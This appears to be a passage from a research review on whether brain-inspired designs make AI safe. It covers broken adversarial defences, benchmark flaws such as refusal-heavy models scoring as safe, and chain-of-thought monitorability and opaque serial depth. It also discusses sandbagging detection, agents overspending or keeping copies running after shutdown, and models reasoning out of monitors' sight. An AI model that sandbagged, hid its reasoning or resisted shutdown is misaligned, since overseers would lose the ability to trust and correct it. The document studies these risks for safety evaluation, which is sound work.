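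| Brain-like vision | Copying dendrites, V1 or eye movements defeats adversarial examples | Rival researchers, with stronger attacks | Tested and failed, apart from a small benefit from the V1 front end | Mostly not; noise did more than the copied filters |
| Spiking networks | Pulses make a network inherently robust | Other spiking-network researchers, with stronger attacks | Tested and failed; as an addition to adversarial training, tested only in part | Pulses alone did not |
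| Homeostatic agents | Set points make an agent stop at enough, and a vulnerable body makes it care | Yoshida and Man, for care; nobody, for restraint | Care tested only in part; restraint never tested | No; a shared drive produced the help |
| Innate reward system | Copied social drives would keep a learning machine kind | Nobody | Never tested | Unknown |
| Empathy and care | A machine that represents others like itself, or cares for them, will not harm them | AE Studio, on language models; Yi Zeng's group, in simulation | Tested only in part; maternal instincts and organic alignment never tested | Unclear for overlap, which had no matched control |

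### Why only the robustness claims failed

Claims about adversarial examples are unusually easy to refute. Researchers agree on which images to use, how much they can be changed and how to score the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also points out that a critic needs only one successful attack to show that a defence can be bypassed, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

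Claims about motives have no shared test like the one for attacks on image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testing became much less clear when the field moved from image classifiers to language models. An attack on a classifier had to stay within a fixed limit, and it succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. With a language model, any text might be an attack, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and a model that refuses every request looks perfectly safe.

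These difficulties arise even when researchers only want to know whether a piece of text is harmful. It is harder still to test whether a machine would seize resources, or look after strangers when it had nothing to gain. The proposals about motives therefore look better in the table than they should, because nobody has given them tests as severe as the ones the vision systems failed.

### Early success against weak tests

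Most of the encouraging results came from the designers' own tests, which were often too weak to find a failure. The saturated networks got their best scores against a one-step attack. The V1 front end was tested on changes too small for an ordinary image file to record, and many spiking networks were tested with attacks that used a poor approximation of the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of gradient masking:

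- One-step attacks do more damage than attacks with many steps.
- Attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with full access.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

Researchers then began to treat passing all five checks as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the checklist misses some cases. They are especially wary of defences that inject noise, which often appear robust mostly because they mask gradients. This warning is a reason for caution about the V1 front end, which depended heavily on noise.

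Tests of good conduct can be too weak even without an attacker. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

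F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. AE Studio's burglar test has a similar weakness, because one fixed answer would have earned a perfect score.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail that is supposed to make a language model refuse harmful requests. It reports that the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on which text filled one of the guardrail's internal slots. The attack, the prompts and the judge were the same each time. A stronger attack would not expose this kind of flaw.

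### What the biology added

In the two robustness cases, an engineer could add the useful ingredients without studying the brain. Noise accounted for most of the V1 front end's benefit, and coarse inputs accounted for part of the spiking networks' benefit. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, is more favorable to the V1 model. It reports that removing or altering any component lowered robustness, and that the altered networks still did better than one without the V1 model. But when Dapello and colleagues replaced the monkey-based filter settings with evenly spread ones, robustness did not measurably fall. The survey also reports that noise helped more when present only in training than when present only in use, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from what the later layers learn.

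The premise behind copying visual neurons may also be wrong. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, developed a way to make adversarial attacks directly on neural activity in primates' visual systems, and found that the neurons were about as easy to disturb as adversarially trained networks.

Biologically inspired ideas did better in the experiments on cooperation. Hamilton's rule correctly predicted when robots would share food, and agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations fed their partners once the agents shared their partners' drive. Hamilton's rule explains why helping spreads, so the experimenters knew in advance which quantities to vary. The V1 front end's designers started from a correlation between resembling the brain and resisting attack, so they had to guess which part of the resemblance mattered. A biological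 feature may be more likely to carry over to a machine when someone already understands how it produces the behaviour, though a handful of cases can't establish this. The successes also came from toy worlds in which agents helped others like themselves.

### How defences without biology fared

The failures would count against biological inspiration only if other ideas had done better. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. A model trained with adversarial training, one of the nine defences, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

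Designers responded by testing their defences more thoroughly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen newer defences from leading conferences. The designers had already tested nearly all of these against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, such as error-correcting codes, Fourier transforms or ensembles of networks, and reported every one they chose. They got past all thirteen with known techniques, and most were no more robust than an undefended network. They did not conclude that the ideas were worthless, since another version of an idea might still work.

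Twenty of the 22 defences in these two reviews (91%) broke at least partly. All three brain-inspired vision systems also fell well short of their claims. If every kind of defence had a 91% chance of failing, all three would fail about 75% of the time (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). So the biological record is no worse than the general one, as far as three cases can show.

The same thing has happened outside image classification. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into giving harmful answers or following hidden instructions. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that designers of privacy defences have repeated the mistake of changing the gradients that attackers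 rely on and then testing only against fixed attacks.

The approaches that survived, adversarial training and defences with mathematical guarantees, did not come from copying the brain. This is only mild evidence against biologically inspired proposals, because so few ideas of any kind survived. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that more than 50 defences from top machine learning venues have been bypassed.

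The surviving defences also have serious limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other types of attack. The guarantees from randomised smoothing typically do not cover even all the changes that are too small for a person to notice. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a test that plants deliberately mislabelled examples in the training data. This test exposed weaknesses in both kinds of defence that standard tests had missed.

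Several designers of brain-inspired systems hoped to combine them with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues reported that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a new component masks the gradient, the attack used in training fails to find real adversarial examples, so the network never learns to resist them.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

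Nobody has compiled a similar failure rate for claims about motives. Research on safety benchmarks suggests that a high score would often be hard to interpret anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each language model a general capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely the models' ranks on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranks. For image classifiers, they measured capability by ordinary accuracy.

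| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising naturally difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resisting gradient-based attacks | −41.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −46.1% |
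| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A brain-like design that only made a model more capable would raise its score on ETHICS, but recognising a moral norm is different from following it. Resistance to PGD attacks did not rise with capability, so the brain-inspired vision systems did not fail simply because they were poor classifiers.

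A later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. More capable models did worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour, and scores on a popular test of social bias correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other tests of bias. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that eight safety benchmarks, given to 134 models, measure three separate abilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety.

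A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. Wang, Han and colleagues compared 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, had the best safety score. On R-Judge, it labelled 96% of harmless records unsafe, more than any other model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so its scores don't separate restraint from lack of skill. The same problem affects any claim that a simple simulated agent is harmless because of its drives.

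Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between a model's AgentHarm score and its ability to recognise harmless records in the first seven models they tested, but a correlation of 0.02 with 18 models. AE Studio tested its overlap method on three language models, too few to show how the effect varies from one model to another.

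### The bitter lesson

Some proposals were never refuted because their systems never became capable enough to do much harm. Psi agents drove around a simulated island, and Waser's and Loosemore's designs were never built. Meanwhile, the field moved to large networks trained on huge amounts of data.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers an explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers often build their own understanding of a problem into a machine. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computing power overtake this approach. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and speech recognition went through a similar change. Sutton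 concludes that machines modelled on "how we think we think" do worse in the long run.

The essay explains why nobody found out whether hand-designed minds would have been unsafe: developers had little reason to keep enlarging a system that performed worse than its rivals. Even a safe architecture protects few people if hardly anyone uses it. But the essay is about capability, so it doesn't show that hand-designed minds would have been unsafe.

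Sutton's argument counts against some biological ideas more than others. Evolution and animals also solve problems by search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends. The argument applies less to Byrnes's plan than to Waser's, because Byrnes's plan leaves knowledge to a general learning system and specifies only the rewards. More computing power helps a machine pursue its rewards, but a designer still has to work out which rewards to choose.

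Biology has also contributed a great deal to capable AI. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons, and reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals learn. Sutton's essay notes that modern vision systems kept convolution, in which a network checks every part of an image for the same small pattern. Convolutional networks descend from Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, which was based on studies of the visual cortex.

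These successful designs borrowed a loose principle from biology and left the details to training. According to the 2024 survey on cognitive models, the analogy between convolutional networks and the brain holds only at a "crude conceptual level". That resemblance was enough to help machines recognise objects, but it did not make them as resistant to doctored images as humans are.

Ren and colleagues apply the bitter lesson to safety research. They advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow, and to leave those that larger models are likely to solve anyway. A biological safety feature would be most valuable if its benefit lasted as the system became more capable, but tests on small networks and simulated robots can't establish whether it would last.

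### Which cases enter the record

Outsiders can usually retest a defence only if its code still works. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. They narrowed these to 211 that definitely did, had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they could reproduce only 46. Most of the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions. A defence may therefore keep its original score indefinitely if its designers don't share working code that others could use to refute it.

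The way researchers choose targets also distorts the count. Breaking a single defence seldom qualifies as a research contribution, so critics tend to publish after breaking eight or ten at once. Failed attempts give them less to report, so the published failure rate is probably too high for the defences they examined, but this is no evidence about the many they ignored.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* predicts that outside tests of language models will become rarer, because attacking the models takes a lot of time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues' tests of twelve defences show that a well-resourced team can still do this work. Automation may help. When Carlini and colleagues had AI agents attack real research defences, an agent using Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, broke 30% of them. Models have become far more capable since then, so a designer may soon be able to get a hostile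 test cheaply.

Proposals about motives have a different bias. Many appeared as essays or books, which did not have to report an experiment. A vision paper usually needs a robustness score to be accepted, and critics can check that score. Vague or purely theoretical claims can therefore last longer than precise ones.

Some successes may also no longer be labeled "biologically inspired", because engineers stop mentioning where an idea came from once it works well, as they have with convolution. The designs that still have the label are more likely to be new or unproven, so a survey of them will make biology look less useful to AI than it has been.

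## How to judge a new proposal

The eight cases suggest a procedure for judging new designs whose architecture is supposed to make them safe. Each step comes from a mistake or a gap in one of the cases.

1. Write the claim as a property that a stranger could measure. Nobody can test Hinton's maternal instincts until someone specifies what a machine that has them will and won't do.
2. Name the mechanism, and say in advance what result would show that it is absent. The V1 front end copied the settings of monkey neurons, but evenly spread settings protected the network just as well.
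3. Build a matched control without the biological feature. AE Studio had no such control, so its models may have learned to name the right room without any help from self-other overlap.
4. Have an outsider design a test for this particular system. Ensemble everything everywhere did well under standard attacks but lost most of its robustness under attacks adapted to it.
5. Plant a failure and check that the test finds it. The attack that made the same defence look strong missed many adversarial examples that critics had made sure were there.
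6. Repeat the test as the system becomes more capable. Ashby's kind of search settled a few magnets in seconds, but would outlast the universe with a thousand variables that had to settle together.
7. Measure what the feature costs in performance. Adversarial training protects image classifiers but lowers their ordinary accuracy.
8. Find out whether the property survives further training and whether developers would adopt the design. AE Studio never stopped its overlap training while the reward for deception continued, and nobody built Waser's moral emotions.

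### Turning an architecture into a number

A safety claim about architecture can be precise enough to check before anyone trains the system. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. The monitoring works partly because a standard model can do only a limited number of calculations in a row before it must produce the next piece of text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through anything readable.

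Depth is calculated by breaking the network into operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. By this count, the smallest of four Gemma 3 language models has a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest has a depth of at most 11,662.

Suppose a model has an opaque serial depth of 10,000 for each piece of text and reasons for 1,000 steps. The depth stays at 10,000 if the model writes down every step, but rises to 10 million if it passes its internal activity straight from one step to the next.

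*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific rule for what counts as readable, so that a developer can work out the depth from the design, the training plan and the intended use. However, the figure ignores any later training that makes the text unintelligible. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but people may still be unable to follow it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of whether monitoring works.

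Proponents of biological designs could make equally specific predictions. Pihlakas, for example, could predict how far a homeostatic agent will stock up beyond its targets when its supplies are unreliable.

### What a passed test is worth

A test that finds no problem is informative only if it would have found one that was there. Researchers can check this for language models by training a model to misbehave in a known way and asking auditors to work out what is wrong with it. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of such an exercise, which evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) adds that the planted misbehaviour should be at least as hard to find as any in current commercial models. Otherwise auditors may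 find the planted misbehaviour but miss real misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

The effect of missed failures is larger than it looks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of architecture-level safety claims are true, that every true claim passes the test, and that the test misses 40% of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, the 10 true ones pass, but so do 36 of the 90 false ones. Only 10 of the 46 claims that pass are true, or about 22%. In general, if p is the share of claims that are true and m is the share of false claims that the test misses, the chance that a claim is true once it has passed is

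p / (p + (1 − p)m)

| False claims that the test misses | False claims that pass, out of 90 | Chance that a claim is true after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 22% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 69% |
| 0.5% | 0.45 | 96% |

A second weak test helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first's. If two tests each miss 40% of false claims independently, about 14 of the 90 false claims pass both, and the chance that a claim that passes is true rises from about 22% to 41%. But two attacks that follow the same masked gradient will probably miss the same failures, which leaves the chance close to 22%.

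The 10% is a guess. It is close to the share of defences that survived the two reviews of attacks on image classifiers, but nobody knows what share of claims about motives would survive. The miss rate is easier to estimate, because researchers can plant failures and count how many the test catches. If it catches 59 out of 59 planted failures, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of failures of that kind. This assumes that the planted failures resemble the real ones.

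A failed test needs checking too, because the attack itself can be faulty, as in Zhang and colleagues' first report on Ensemble everything everywhere.

### The procedure applied to Artificial Id

*Artificial Id*, which the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov published in September 2026, is a useful test case. It draws openly on biology and clearly separates what its experiment showed from what it only proposes.

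Today's AI agents usually run inside a harness, software that sets a language model's goals and controls when it starts, retries and stops. People write most of these rules by hand. Shkolnikov would replace some of them with an "id", a component that adjusts how strongly the agent pursues each of its current activities. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to do those activities. The results would feed back into the id, which would keep its state from one task to the next.

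The experiment tested whether a drive can arise in a component too simple to reason:

1. A simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish with food in one place. A controller with only 20 parameters helps to steer it, along with a crude guidance signal.
2. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food.
3. When a controller expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the body.
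4. The cycle continues for 100 lifetimes, in 2,048 parallel lineages.

No controller receives a reward or an instruction to find food. Controllers that stay near food last longer and leave more copies. This is still selection, as Shkolnikov acknowledges, but the designer doesn't score the behaviour.

In the easiest world, the controllers evolved a constant backward push instead of learning to use their sensors. Combined with the guidance signal, this push parked the body just inside the feeding area. A steering controller that Shkolnikov built by hand did better. Like Karl Sims's creatures that gained speed by falling over, the evolved controllers worked in a way that their designer did not expect.

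Shkolnikov then made the guidance signal out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked well. The controllers learned to sense the food, and in three runs they spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near it. With the best constant push, the figure was 41%. In a control where food did not affect a controller's lifetime, the populations stayed below 41%.

In the last world, Shkolnikov reversed the food sensor, so that food on the left seemed to be on the right. Populations that had stopped adapting spent less than 1% of their time near food, while those that kept adapting recovered to more than 41% in all three runs. When Shkolnikov instead moved the food to another source, the populations that kept adapting reached 80%, 54% and 72%, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for those that had stopped.

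These results support the claim that a useful drive can emerge without reasoning or a stated goal. Shkolnikov's complete design also includes an alignment boundary, which is a set of controls outside the id that determine which signals the id may learn from, what it may remember, what it may do and which limits it may never trade away. Shkolnikov writes that "neither the integrated id–ego system nor that boundary is tested here". Of the paper's nine listed risks, two appeared in the experiment, the mechanism implies a third, and six remain untested, including the risk that copies of an agent keep running after someone shuts it down.

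Shkolnikov argues only that a separate id makes it easier to identify the parts of an agent that need watching, not that it makes the agent safe.

| Question | Answer for *Artificial Id* so far |
|---|---|
| Is the claim measurable? | Not yet. "Easier to inspect" needs a figure, such as the share of harmful changes that a monitor catches |
| What would show the mechanism absent? | For the drive, no improvement when food extends a controller's life. Nothing comparable for safety |
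| Is there a matched control? | For the drive, yes. For safety, no |
| Has an outsider run an adaptive test and checked it on a planted failure? | No |
| Does the benefit last as capability grows? | Unknown. The controller had 20 parameters |
| What does it cost in performance? | Unknown for a complete agent |
| Does safe behaviour survive further learning? | Unknown, and the id is meant to keep learning |
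| Would developers adopt it? | Possibly, since many want agents that run for longer with less supervision |

Continued learning is the most serious difficulty. A frozen id may become useless when the world changes, as the reversed sensor showed. But an id that keeps adapting can lose a safe habit just as it loses an outdated one, if breaking a rule helps it persist. Shkolnikov proposes enforcing permissions and hard limits from outside. That can stop an agent from spending money without authorisation, but not from spending its authorised budget on something harmful.

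The id could also make the agent harder to inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a model can repeatedly read, process and rewrite a memory that people can't interpret, its opaque serial depth has no fixed limit. Shkolnikov's claim would be more convincing if the id had to store its state in a form people can read.

The next experiment should join a small id to a weak language model. Researchers could build three versions of the agent, one with an adapting id, one with a frozen id and one with an ordinary harness. All three would have the same model, tools, memory and permissions. Each would work through a long series of tasks under a spending limit, in an environment where overspending sometimes lets it run longer. The researchers would count every attempt to overspend, including those the permission system blocked.

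If attempts became more common over time only in the agent with the adapting id, continued adaptation would be the likely cause. Three runs would not be enough, because if the problem appeared in 5% of runs, they would miss it 86% of the time.

To test whether the id makes inspection easier, the researchers could breed some ids to overspend and mix them with normal ones. Two groups of auditors would try to pick out the bad agents, but only one group could see the state of the id. If both groups did equally well, the separate id would have added nothing to inspection.

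### Whether these demands would kill young ideas

Funding research requires different evidence from relying on its result. Few new ideas have already been tested against a matched control and examined by a hostile reviewer, and a researcher with a small budget may fear that nobody will fund anything if both are required. But these requirements apply to relying on a result, so a proposal can be funded before it meets them.

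A funder needs a claim that could turn out to be false, a plausible mechanism, and a reason to think the answer is worth the cost. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and a design that works would be worth $10 million. Even with a 10% chance of success, the test's expected value is $1 million, ten times its cost.

If replacing an existing safeguard with the new design would save $1 million on success and lose $20 million on failure, the replacement makes sense only when the design has more than a 20/21 chance of working, or about 95%. In the earlier example, the probability that a claim is true after it passes a test with a 5% miss rate is still well below that. Adding the design to existing safeguards is less risky, provided it doesn't weaken them, as some additions to adversarial training did.

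Early checks can also be cheap. AE Studio's training runs were short, so a matched control would have cost little. Funding is harder to justify when the experiment itself could do harm, which is a reason to start with a weak model without internet access.

### Safety cases and claims about architecture

A developer can justify relying on a system with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the UK nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. For example, a developer might claim that an agent will not exceed its spending limit, give test results as evidence, and explain why success in the tests should carry over to real use.

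In aviation or nuclear power, much of the argument that a system is safe can come from its design. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that this depends on stable architectures and known ways of failing. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour can change with a new prompt or further training. A description of the architecture therefore supports much weaker conclusions about the safety of an AI model than about the safety of a jet engine.

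Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying too heavily on developers' failure to find problems before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They want developers to consider the dangers of a new architecture before building it, including the danger that it will hide its reasoning.

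The brain-inspired vision systems show that a good safety case needs both sound reasoning and strong tests. Their designers had reasons to expect the systems to be robust, and test results seemed to confirm this, but the tests were too weak to expose the flaws in the reasoning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests combining independent arguments about a model's training, behaviour and internal workings, so that the case might hold up even if each argument has flaws. It also says that its approach can't yet support a strong argument that a model is aligned.

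Some developers already submit such arguments to outsiders. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion.

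Architecture became a public issue in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its model Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that part of Astra used recurrent depth, in which data passes through the same layers more than once. This saves computing power, but some of the model's reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Several critics worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the method and taking it further.

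Sheffield and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This figure was reassuring about the architecture but did not show whether monitoring worked. They also report that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, for reasons that remain unclear.

Astra also illustrates how a cheaper architecture can win adoption even if it is harder to oversee. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a coordination problem in which all developers might benefit from keeping reasoning readable, but each fears losing to competitors that don't. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to consider monitorability when they choose an architecture. They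 might, for example, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

Disclosure of monitorability is still incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice developers report it to the EU's AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each omit at least one.

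Redwood Research wants outside experts to verify claims about depth, which they could do by interviewing employees without seeing the architecture. It also proposes that they review the evidence on monitoring about every six months, and possibly whenever a new architecture greatly increases depth. Regular review matters because today's safeguards depend on features that may not last. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and, according to AISI, identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade.

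Developers who sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI can skip independent evaluation of a new model if they show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison covers benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture, but two models with the same architecture can behave differently after different training. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that DiffusionGemma, which has an unusual architecture, keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warns that extensive training on outcomes alone might make such a model's internal reasoning much more opaque.
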